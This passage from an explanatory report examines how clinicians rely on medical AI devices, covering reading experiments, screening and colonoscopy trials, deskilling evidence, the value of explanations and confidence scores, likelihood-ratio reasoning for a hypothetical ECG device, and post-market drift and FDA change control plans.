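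Giving the AI's advice too little weight loses some of its benefit, but should not make anyone less accurate than they were alone. The harm came from a second mistake, which was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is higher than the chance for most patients, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will become more worried. But the AI's lower estimate already takes the shadow into account, so it should usually be reassuring. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, when combining the two correctly would have lowered them. As a result, AI assistance improved accuracy when the AI's prediction was confident that disease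 was absent, and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain.

Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Results also varied widely around the average, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would improve. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, according to a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

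The same clinician can both under-rely and over-rely on AI advice, so these results need not contradict the mammography experiment. Someone who gives every AI output a quarter of its proper weight will waste much of the right advice and still move towards the wrong advice. Telling that person to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other. Radiologists did differ between the two experiments in how strongly they responded to advice. The mammography readers saw a definite category after a run of 10 correct ones, while the X-ray readers saw probabilities. Either the format or the run of correct advice might have contributed to the difference.

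### Trials in real care

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomised nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 5.0 in the usual arm, with the same specificity. If radiologists had been missing many cancers because the AI gave no warning, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds in the AI arm. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the usual arm. This is good evidence that combining radiologists with this AI was safe in this programme. It does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because an accurate AI can improve results even if radiologists notice few of its errors.

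The evidence from colonoscopy is similar. Software marks possible polyps on the video while the endoscopist examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). Sánchez reports a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that detection improved regardless of the endoscopist's skill in more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Endoscopists can dismiss a false mark fairly easily by looking at the bowel wall, which may be why over-reliance does less damage in colonoscopy.

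There is less evidence on language models in care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. To check whether physicians were copying the chatbot, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who did not. The classifier did little better than guessing, and history-taking, diagnosis, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway. The analysis also did not isolate the cases that matter for over-reliance, in which the chatbot was wrong.

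### Why reliance goes wrong

One mechanism is anchoring, or staying too close to the first estimate. Clinicians who see the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it, while those who decide first may stick to their own decision. Goh and colleagues suggested that sticking to an initial decision was one reason GPT-4 helped so little, but they did not test this. Agarwal and colleagues varied the order in which radiologists read with and without AI, and found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality.

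The reading studies found that inexperience makes people more likely to accept advice. In interviews by Health Education England, then responsible for training NHS staff, participants warned that junior clinicians may accept AI advice uncritically on conditions they know little about. Some experts regarded AI suggestions as "equivalent at best" to their own judgement. That attitude protects them from bad advice but could also lead them to reject good advice.

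The evidence that time pressure matters comes more from interviews than from these experiments. Some of Health Education England's interviewees thought that clinicians who are short of time, especially at the edge of their expertise, may prefer a decisive answer to a probability. Haste plausibly makes clinicians' use of AI advice worse, but the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment combined the evidence badly even without a time limit.

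How hard the AI's output is to check probably matters at least as much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to the AI more as its output became harder to verify. This suggests a risk of over-reliance on the FDA's hypothetical ECG device, because a cardiologist usually cannot see in the tracing what the model has detected.

Clinicians can also under-rely on AI because they remember earlier errors. Agarwal and colleagues compare their result to algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Health Education England notes that early computer tools often worked badly and made extra work, which left some experienced clinicians sceptical of new ones. Clinicians could easily react this way to the ECG device in the clinic with 2% prevalence. About nine in ten of its flags there are false, so a clinician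 who remembers the false ones may ignore a correct one.

### What radiologists say about trust

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich who had all used AI. All 18 said that speed affects whether they use a tool, and 17 named accuracy and reliability as important for trust. Sixteen cared which institution was behind the product and generally preferred universities and hospitals to companies. Eleven wanted published or statistical evidence of performance, and 10 said that colleagues' opinions influenced them. Slow software and many false positives put them off, and one radiologist would not use even an accurate tool if it took ten minutes per scan.

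Most of these are reasons to trust or distrust a product as a whole. A good reputation may be a fair reason to try the software, but it doesn't help clinicians decide whether the output for the next patient is right.

Radiologists' stated trust in AI does not match well with their behavior in experiments. In the chest X-ray study, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice, yet as a group they gave its evidence about a quarter of the proper weight. Seven of the 18 interviewees raised concerns about over-reliance, mostly as a future problem, but very experienced radiologists had already followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. The studies involved different people and tools, so the comparison is loose, but it supports measuring reliance separately from trust.

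Fifteen of the interviewees also insisted on human oversight. Chupetlovska and colleagues point out that heavy workloads make AI attractive and make careful oversight harder.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how endoscopists who had become used to AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

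The study's proposed explanation is that people who get used to prompts become less attentive without them. That is plausible, but the study was an observational before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture, or the endoscopists may have worked faster. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

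The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. In the second period the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% the same centres had achieved without it. If only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%, because a randomised trial had found that this software raises detection by about 20%. A change in patients or workload would lower both rates, but so would a loss of attention that persisted even with the AI on, and the data cannot show which happened. Budzyń and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the second explanation.

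The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates. The researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall at the next measurement by chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, which matter most for cancer, did not change.

Later studies have not reproduced the decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among those who were already good at it. In a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, seven inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment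 for differences between patients, the before and after rates were nearly the same. This is evidence against both a lasting loss and a lasting gain in skill, but these endoscopists were inexperienced, while those in the Polish study were veterans.

In the Japanese study, endoscopists found more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without AI. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out this difference and suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. The difference in cancers was too large to be explained by chance, but the study was not randomised, so the rooms may have received different patients. An invasive cancer is also harder to overlook than a small polyp, so distraction explains that result less convincingly than the others.

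It is reasonable to suspect that experienced clinicians lose skill when they use AI, but so far only one worrying study supports this. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all, and a study of experienced clinicians cannot rule that out. Two of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues feared this for residents who always have AI, and one compared it to learning to drive only in automatic cars.

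### Remedies

A remedy for over-reliance should make clinicians reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Clinician A in the earlier example accepted 80 of 85 right answers and 10 of 15 wrong ones, and so made 15 errors. Suppose a warning about AI mistakes led A to accept only 68 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance would fall, but A would make 25 errors instead of 15.

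Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

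This is the most promising result so far, because a signal about the individual case can in principle separate right advice from wrong, whereas a general accuracy figure is the same for every case. But the trial tested the two together, and its main result combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. A gain of 7.6 points could mean that scores rose by about 20 points where the advice was wrong and fell by 5 where it was right. If so, the same remedy would lower the average score by about 2.5 points with a model that was wrong in only one case in ten. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than natural errors, which similar models may share.

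One reason for clinicians to record their own reading first is that it gives them an independent judgement to compare with the AI's. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI before seeing its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues used this as a check on their other designs and do not present it as a successful remedy. A first reading does not show the radiologist how much of the AI's evidence is new, so it does not correct the double counting. But it lets a hospital see when radiologists changed their minds because of the AI, and whether the change was for the better.

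General training and sample cases have not worked well. The radiologists in that experiment had seen the AI's accuracy figures for various conditions and 50 example X-rays with its output, and had passed a comprehension test, but they still misused the AI. Practice in which clinicians commit to an answer and then learn whether they and the AI were right might work better. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that pairs a lecture on AI's limitations with practice using a chatbot, but a pilot with students doesn't show whether such training would help practising clinicians.

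None of these studies shows separately that a remedy led clinicians to reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their results that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Few hospitals could send cases to the AI alone, since most authorised devices are for use by a clinician, not in place of one. Having radiologists read some cases without the prediction is more practical. A hospital could ask the maker whether the software can withhold uncertain predictions, and then test whether that helps.

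A hospital that has tested the ECG device on stored tracings can use the same tracings to give clinicians practice with feedback. Clinicians could decide whether each patient needs an echocardiogram, see the device's output, decide again, and then learn what the echocardiogram showed. The set should include tracings the device is known to handle poorly, such as poor recordings and those from patients with pacemakers, so that clinicians learn to recognise them. Where wrong outputs look the same as right ones, practice can teach clinicians how often the device errs, but not which outputs are wrong.

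## Explanations, confidence scores and the decision about one patient

Many AI devices display something alongside the output to help clinicians judge it, such as a coloured overlay on the scan, a list of the factors that mattered most, or a percentage for the model's confidence. In experiments, explanations tend to make clinicians more willing to accept a device's advice but seldom make them better at spotting wrong advice. Clinicians can decide about a single patient more dependably by using the device's measured error rates to combine its output with their own estimate.

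### What common explanations show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, the method researchers have tested most often with clinicians, calculates how strongly the model's score depends on what it detected in each region and lays the result over the image. The map shows which regions affected the score but not what the model detected in them. A bright patch at the base of the left lung could mean the model responded to a shadow, the edge of the heart or a wire across the chest. A coloured stretch of ECG is even less helpful if the tracing looks normal there.

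Models that use patient records often come with a list of influential factors. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide the gap between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction among the model's inputs. If the average is 10% and the patient's risk is 24%, the list might credit 9 percentage points to a blood marker of heart strain, 4 to age and 3 to blood pressure, and subtract 2 for a normal kidney test. These numbers describe the model's calculation, so they do not show that treating the patient's blood pressure would lower the risk by 3 points.

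In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals mostly liked SHAP charts, though one said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Many said that the factors shown matched their clinical experience. Such a match is weak evidence that a prediction is right, because a model can use sensible factors and still get the risk wrong. An odd factor is more informative. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) quotes a clinician whose project produced a model that relied on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised it as "complete nonsense", because the hormone level only indicated which patients were taking a drug reserved for the very sick.

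Some software shows similar past cases with their known diagnoses. Clinicians are used to comparing cases, but here the model computes the similarity, and it may match two scans because they came from the same machine. Other software shows a counterfactual, an altered version of the patient's image that would have changed the output.

Language models can generate written reasons for their answers. A model can produce a good argument for an answer it reached in some other way, even though the argument reads like an account of how it reached that answer.

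### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) takes the second definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the explanation. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used commercial language models on medical exam questions, removing the steps of each model's written reasoning one at a time and checking whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same without a step, it did not depend on that step, however sensible the step sounded.

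Clinicians cannot run this test during a consultation, and the checks they can make are poor substitutes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) evaluated language models on 150 exam questions and found that a model can answer consistently, and different models can agree, even when the reasoning differs or was made up after the answer was reached. A doctor who asks twice and gets the same answer therefore learns that the model is consistent, but not whether its stated reasons led to the answer.

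A faithful explanation can also describe a bad model. If a heat map correctly shows that a pneumonia model based its output on the patient's bones, the clinician has a good reason to disregard that output. Explanations ought to be most useful in cases like this.

### An experiment with biased models

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment on this situation. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

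| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did about 2 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a little or not at all. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did show the models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

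The experiment shows that clinicians in a brief online exercise did not use a warning they were shown. It does not show that the explanations did harm, because accuracy fell further without them. Some later writers have read more into the result than it supports. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, cites the 9.1-point fall in a passage on the harm that transparency can do.

### Comparing types of explanation

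A 2024 experiment led from Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis in 93% of cases with boxes and 85% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were correct in only 24% of cases with boxes and 26% with typical examples.

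Physicians also sided with the AI more quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not the advice was right, but they did not rate the advice as significantly more useful. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that either kind is better than none. Radiologists prepared the explanations by hand, so the study tested how doctors react to explanations, not whether AI-generated explanations are faithful.

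The most encouraging recent result comes from giving clinicians the AI's reasons in writing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis only, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Those who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

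Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their own figures give this little support. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with almost none. The difference was clearer for right diagnoses, which they accepted 91% to 94% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 81% to 90% of the time with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps (80% against 75%). The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

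The ranked list did worst when its first diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists still gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors see five named options as a complete set and stop thinking of others. A hospital should not assume that software is safer because it offers alternatives.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same pattern as the step-by-step result. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper describes this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but cautions against treating it as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

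Accepting more of a device's advice can help or harm, depending on how often the advice is right. In the clinic with 2% prevalence, most of the ECG device's flags are false. If an explanation made clinicians there believe more flags without helping them tell true flags from false ones, most of the additional flags they believed would be false.

### What the reviews add

Reviews of the wider research are no more favourable to explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five reported an improvement, six reported no effect and two reported a decline.

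*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, which differed too much for a meta-analysis. Of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Most of the studies were small, with 10 or fewer clinicians in 33 of the 51.

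Heat maps did poorly in the better studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The small gain from adding the heat map could be due to chance, and 31% of the decisions they changed because of it were changed for the worse. In another study, 45 emergency physicians used chest X-ray software with heat maps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

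Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in similar cases and counterfactuals, but the evidence for these is thin. In the largest study, 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactuals more than heat maps, but they were not medical experts, and greater trust does not mean greater accuracy. A study of 16 clinicians found that similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another, with only 10, had some success with software that argued both for and against a diagnosis. This approach is attractive because it makes the clinician choose between arguments, but it needs a much larger trial.

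Explanations probably help most when they point to something the clinician can check independently. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, one type of explanation helped radiologists verify individual lesions and catch local errors, but not evaluate how the software had reached the overall cancer stage. Experience also matters, because it helps clinicians make such checks. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

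### Can doctors rely on a device nobody can explain?

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this question and found no consensus or trend towards one.

One side compares opaque devices to drugs. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and lithium because there is good evidence that they work, although nobody fully understands how. The philosopher Alex London, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that medical theories have often been wrong and that careful testing is a better guide. On this view, patients would die unnecessarily if doctors insisted on an explainable device when an opaque one was more accurate.

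The best objection to the comparison with drugs is that evidence about drugs carries over to new places more reliably than evidence about software. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting made many of the images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures are a reason to demand openness about how developers built and tested a model. They are right that a heat map would not have warned the hospital about its lighting. But the objection still weakens the comparison, because a hospital can usually trust a drug trial done elsewhere but has good reason to test software on its own patients.

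Blackman and Veerapen also argue that requiring explainability can never improve accuracy, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This holds for the best model anyone could build, but a hospital chooses among a few products, and the explainable one may well be the most accurate.

The other side holds that clinicians need reasons in order to catch errors. Its standard example is a model that rated pneumonia patients as lower risk if they had asthma, because hospitals had given those patients intensive care. Somebody had to see which factors the model was using to find the problem because, as with INFLUENCE, testing the model on similar records would not have exposed it.

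That argument is strong for developers and hospital committees, who can examine a model's behaviour across thousands of patients, but weaker for a clinician deciding about one patient. In the experiment with biased models, clinicians had explanations that exposed the fault and still followed the advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises the argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that current explanation methods may not work for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. The trials published since they made this argument mostly support it.

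Clinicians also have to answer to patients. Some writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review think that a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis fails to respect the patient. Others reply that informed consent has only ever required an account of risks and benefits, not of mechanisms, and Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors regularly treat diseases of unknown cause. A doctor can be honest about an opaque device by saying, "The software flagged your heart tracing. Most people it flags here turn out to be fine, but a scan will tell us." This explanation is enough because the scan, not the software, will settle the diagnosis. If a hospital refused someone treatment solely because of a score, the patient could reasonably want to know how the software had produced it, and no one could explain. Blackman and Veerapen accept the case against opaque systems that make decisions on their own.

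### Twenty clinicians on brain implants

Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about closed-loop neurotechnology, in which an implant reads brain signals and adjusts its own electrical stimulation. Nobody can review each adjustment before it happens, which could give these clinicians a particular reason to want explanations.

Nine clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm, and only three brought up formal explanation methods on their own. Six acknowledged that AI models are opaque but were willing to use them anyway. Some compared them to conventional deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which works although doctors do not fully understand why. Eleven were most concerned about the output, including its safety and benefit to patients, and seven wanted firm limits on what the system could do. Four doubted that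 the training data could cover the full range of symptoms.

Unlike an explanation, a hard limit on stimulation protects the patient even when the model is wrong and nobody is watching. But these clinicians had little experience with AI in such implants, because few validated systems exist, and their views may change once they have to deal with a malfunction. Eighteen of the 20 were men. No patients took part, and people with the implant may want more of an explanation than their doctors do.

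### Confidence scores

Like a predicted risk, a confidence score needs to be well calibrated. Many scores are not probabilities, so clinicians should ask the maker whether it has checked the score's calibration, and in which patients. A model can also give a high confidence score for a patient unlike any in its training data, because it has no built-in way to detect such patients.

In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the researchers chose the displayed confidence at random, between 65% and 94%, but it still seemed to affect physicians. When the advice was right, boxes worked better than typical examples for non-radiologists only if the displayed confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. The researchers had also drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so the displayed confidence may not have been the only cause.

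A well-tested score can be much more useful than a flag that reports only "likely" or "not likely", because it can separate strong results from weak ones. The ECG device flags 168 of 200 patients with Disease X and 136 of 800 without it. Suppose its maker also labelled each flag strong or weak, and 110 of the 168 true flags were strong but only 30 of the 136 false ones were. A strong flag would then be about 15 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, and a weak flag only about twice as common. A strong flag would raise a patient's chance of disease from 5% to 44%, while a weak one would raise it to 10%.

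### Devices that decline to answer

Some devices give no answer when they are uncertain. This makes the remaining answers more accurate, but it leaves clinicians with the hardest cases. Suppose a device is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, and its maker changes it to decline the 200 least certain, which include 80 of the errors. Its accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 85% to 91%. It would have been right in 120 of the 200 it now declines, so the change reduces errors overall only if clinicians get more than 60% of those cases right without the device.

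Staff must not treat a missing result as a negative one. They also cannot assume that the device will withhold a result whenever it should. The ECG device rejects recordings that fail its quality checks, but it may accept a clean tracing from a patient with a pacemaker, and the clinician then has to reject the output.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change the estimated chance of disease. For a positive result, it is the share of people with the disease who test positive divided by the share of people without it who do. The ECG device has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, which gives:

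Positive likelihood ratio = 0.84 ÷ (1 − 0.83) = 4.9

Negative likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.84) ÷ 0.83 = 0.19

To use a likelihood ratio, the clinician converts the estimated probability of disease into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A 60% chance of disease means odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5. A positive result with a ratio of 4.9 raises the odds to 1.5 × 4.9 = 7.4, which is a probability of 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 1), or 88%. Few people will do this during a clinic, so the clinical lead could put a table like this one on the device's summary page.

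| Chance of Disease X before the result | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 20% | 55% | 5% |
| 60% | 88% | 22% |

The device's result matters only if it could change what the clinician does. Suppose a cardiologist orders an echocardiogram whenever the chance of disease is at least 10%. The result can change that decision only for patients whose chance of disease beforehand is between about 2% and 37%. Below that range, the chance stays under 10% even after a positive result, and above it, the chance stays over 10% even after a negative one.

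The ratios are averages from the manufacturer's test, and they get worse if the local patients have milder disease. If sensitivity fell to 67% and specificity stayed the same, a negative result would lower a 60% chance of disease only to 37%.

### Counting the same tracing twice

The calculation assumes that the device's result is new information. If the clinician has already used the same ECG to form the estimate, the calculation counts evidence from it twice. Radiologists made this kind of mistake in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

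Suppose a cardiologist puts a patient's chance of Disease X at 10% from the history and examination, then sees unusually tall waves on the ECG and raises it to 30%. The device flags the tracing. Applying the ratio of 4.9 to the 30% gives 68%, but this may count the tall waves twice, because the device may have responded to them too. Applying it to the original 10% gives 35% and counts the tracing only once. The right answer is probably between the two, and closer to 35% the more the cardiologist and the device rely on the same features.

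The easiest solution is to make the first estimate without the ECG. Clinicians should also avoid multiplying by 4.9 again if a repeat ECG is also flagged, because the model is likely to make the same mistake twice about the same heart. A plausible explanation isn't further evidence either, because it comes from the same model and the same tracing.

### A procedure for one patient

Consider a 50-year-old man with chest pain on exertion whose brother has Disease X.

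1. Check that the device applies to him and that the input is good. He is over 22 and has no pacemaker, and the practice recorded a clean 10-second tracing on a compatible machine. If any of these checks had failed, the clinician would ignore the output, whatever it was.
2. Estimate the chance of disease before looking at the output, and preferably before looking at the ECG. A rough figure is enough. Here the clinician settles on 60%, because of the symptoms and the family history.
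3. Weigh the output. The device reports that Disease X is unlikely, which lowers the estimate to about 22%. If the software shows an explanation, the clinician can use it to find something to check, and should be more suspicious of the output if the explanation points to something irrelevant.
4. Seek further evidence when the output and the estimate conflict. A 22% chance is far too high to dismiss, and the device's instructions state that a negative result should not rule out the disease in a patient at high risk. The man needs an echocardiogram. When no test is available in time, the clinician should lean towards the decision that would do less harm if it proved wrong.
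5. Record the reasoning in a line or two, for example: "Estimated 60% before ECG (exertional pain, affected brother). Device negative. Echo ordered, as remaining risk about 22%."

The device could also flag a woman with vague palpitations whose estimated chance of having the disease was only 5%. The flag would raise that estimate to about 21%, so she should have the scan too, although she probably does not have the disease. If her clinician decided against it, perhaps because a recent echocardiogram was normal, the note should give that reason. From "Disagree with AI" alone, neither a colleague nor the patient could tell whether the clinician had information that the device lacked.

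## Monitoring performance after the device is in use

The likelihood ratios on the ECG device's summary page stay accurate only while the software, its inputs and the patients remain much the same. Any of these can change after a hospital has tested the device and started using it. Drift is a change in inputs, patients or practice after release that can alter a device's performance. It can affect a model whose settings never change, and the screen may look the same as before.

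### How performance changes

New equipment is the simplest cause of a change in performance. If a department installs ECG machine software that filters the signal more heavily, the model receives smoother tracings than the ones it was trained on. A new CT scanner can similarly change the images that nodule software receives. Connections between systems can also fail without an error message. In its draft guidance, the FDA advises manufacturers to watch for missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types.

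The mix of patients can also change. Suppose the cardiology clinic starts taking referrals from a local screening campaign, and the prevalence of Disease X there falls from 20% to 15%. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the PPV falls from 55% to 47%. The campaign would probably also bring in patients with milder disease, which would lower the sensitivity.

Changes in coding and clinical practice can affect devices that read patient records. If a hospital tells staff to code past diagnoses more thoroughly, its patients look sicker in their records although their health is the same. If doctors start ordering a blood test for everyone, having had the test is no longer a sign that a doctor was worried. The first version of Epic's sepsis model seems to have depended partly on clinicians' orders, so a change in ordering habits could easily have affected it.

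Clinicians' responses to alerts can make a useful device look inaccurate. Suppose a device flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. If staff act on the flags and prevent half of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate. The PPV then appears to be 20% instead of 40% because the device helped. A maker that retrained the model on these records could teach it to underestimate the risk to such patients. Staff may also grow tired of the alerts and ignore them, which removes the benefit without changing the device's accuracy. A hospital therefore needs to record what clinicians did after each flag, as well as whether the flag was right.

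Users may not notice any of this. The FDA gives two reasons: a highly automated process involves little human contact, and when a device predicts a later event, one staff member may see the prediction and another the outcome. For example, a nurse who records ECGs at a general practice may never see an echocardiogram report.

### Updates and change control plans

Makers also change the software themselves. They can make minor changes without asking the FDA, but usually need a new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device, the maker can later carry out the significant updates specified in the plan without a new application. These plans are optional, so many devices will not have one. The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined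 Change Control Plan* (2025).

A plan describes each change the maker intends to make, how the maker will develop and test it, what results the new version must achieve, and the benefits and risks. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, lists three types of change that are generally suitable for AI devices. The maker may retrain the model to improve its measured performance, extend the inputs the device accepts, for instance to the same signal from another source, or make certain changes to how the device is used, such as adding support for a subgroup of the original patients once it has enough data on them.

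A plan for the ECG device could therefore cover retraining to reduce false alarms or adding a fifth ECG machine. It could not cover changing the device from a screening aid to a test that rules out disease, because the device has to keep its intended use.

The webinar gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Under the plan, the maker can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate, but not a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not mention dosing. If an update fails the plan's tests, the maker will probably need a new FDA submission before releasing it.

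For users, the FDA recommends that the labelling state that the device has a PCCP and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe:

- what changed and how the maker implemented it;
- how the device now performs;
- the data behind the change and the evidence that it works;
- how users will hear about changes, for example through new instructions or a version history.

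The FDA can require labelling that users need for safe use, but this list is advice. Some other useful points appear in the guidance only as questions for makers. These include whether the version number will appear when a clinician reviews an output, whether users can read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, and whether a maker that can rerun old recordings will tell patients and users when a result would have been different. The last question matters because an updated device might flag a patient in April on the same tracing it cleared in March.

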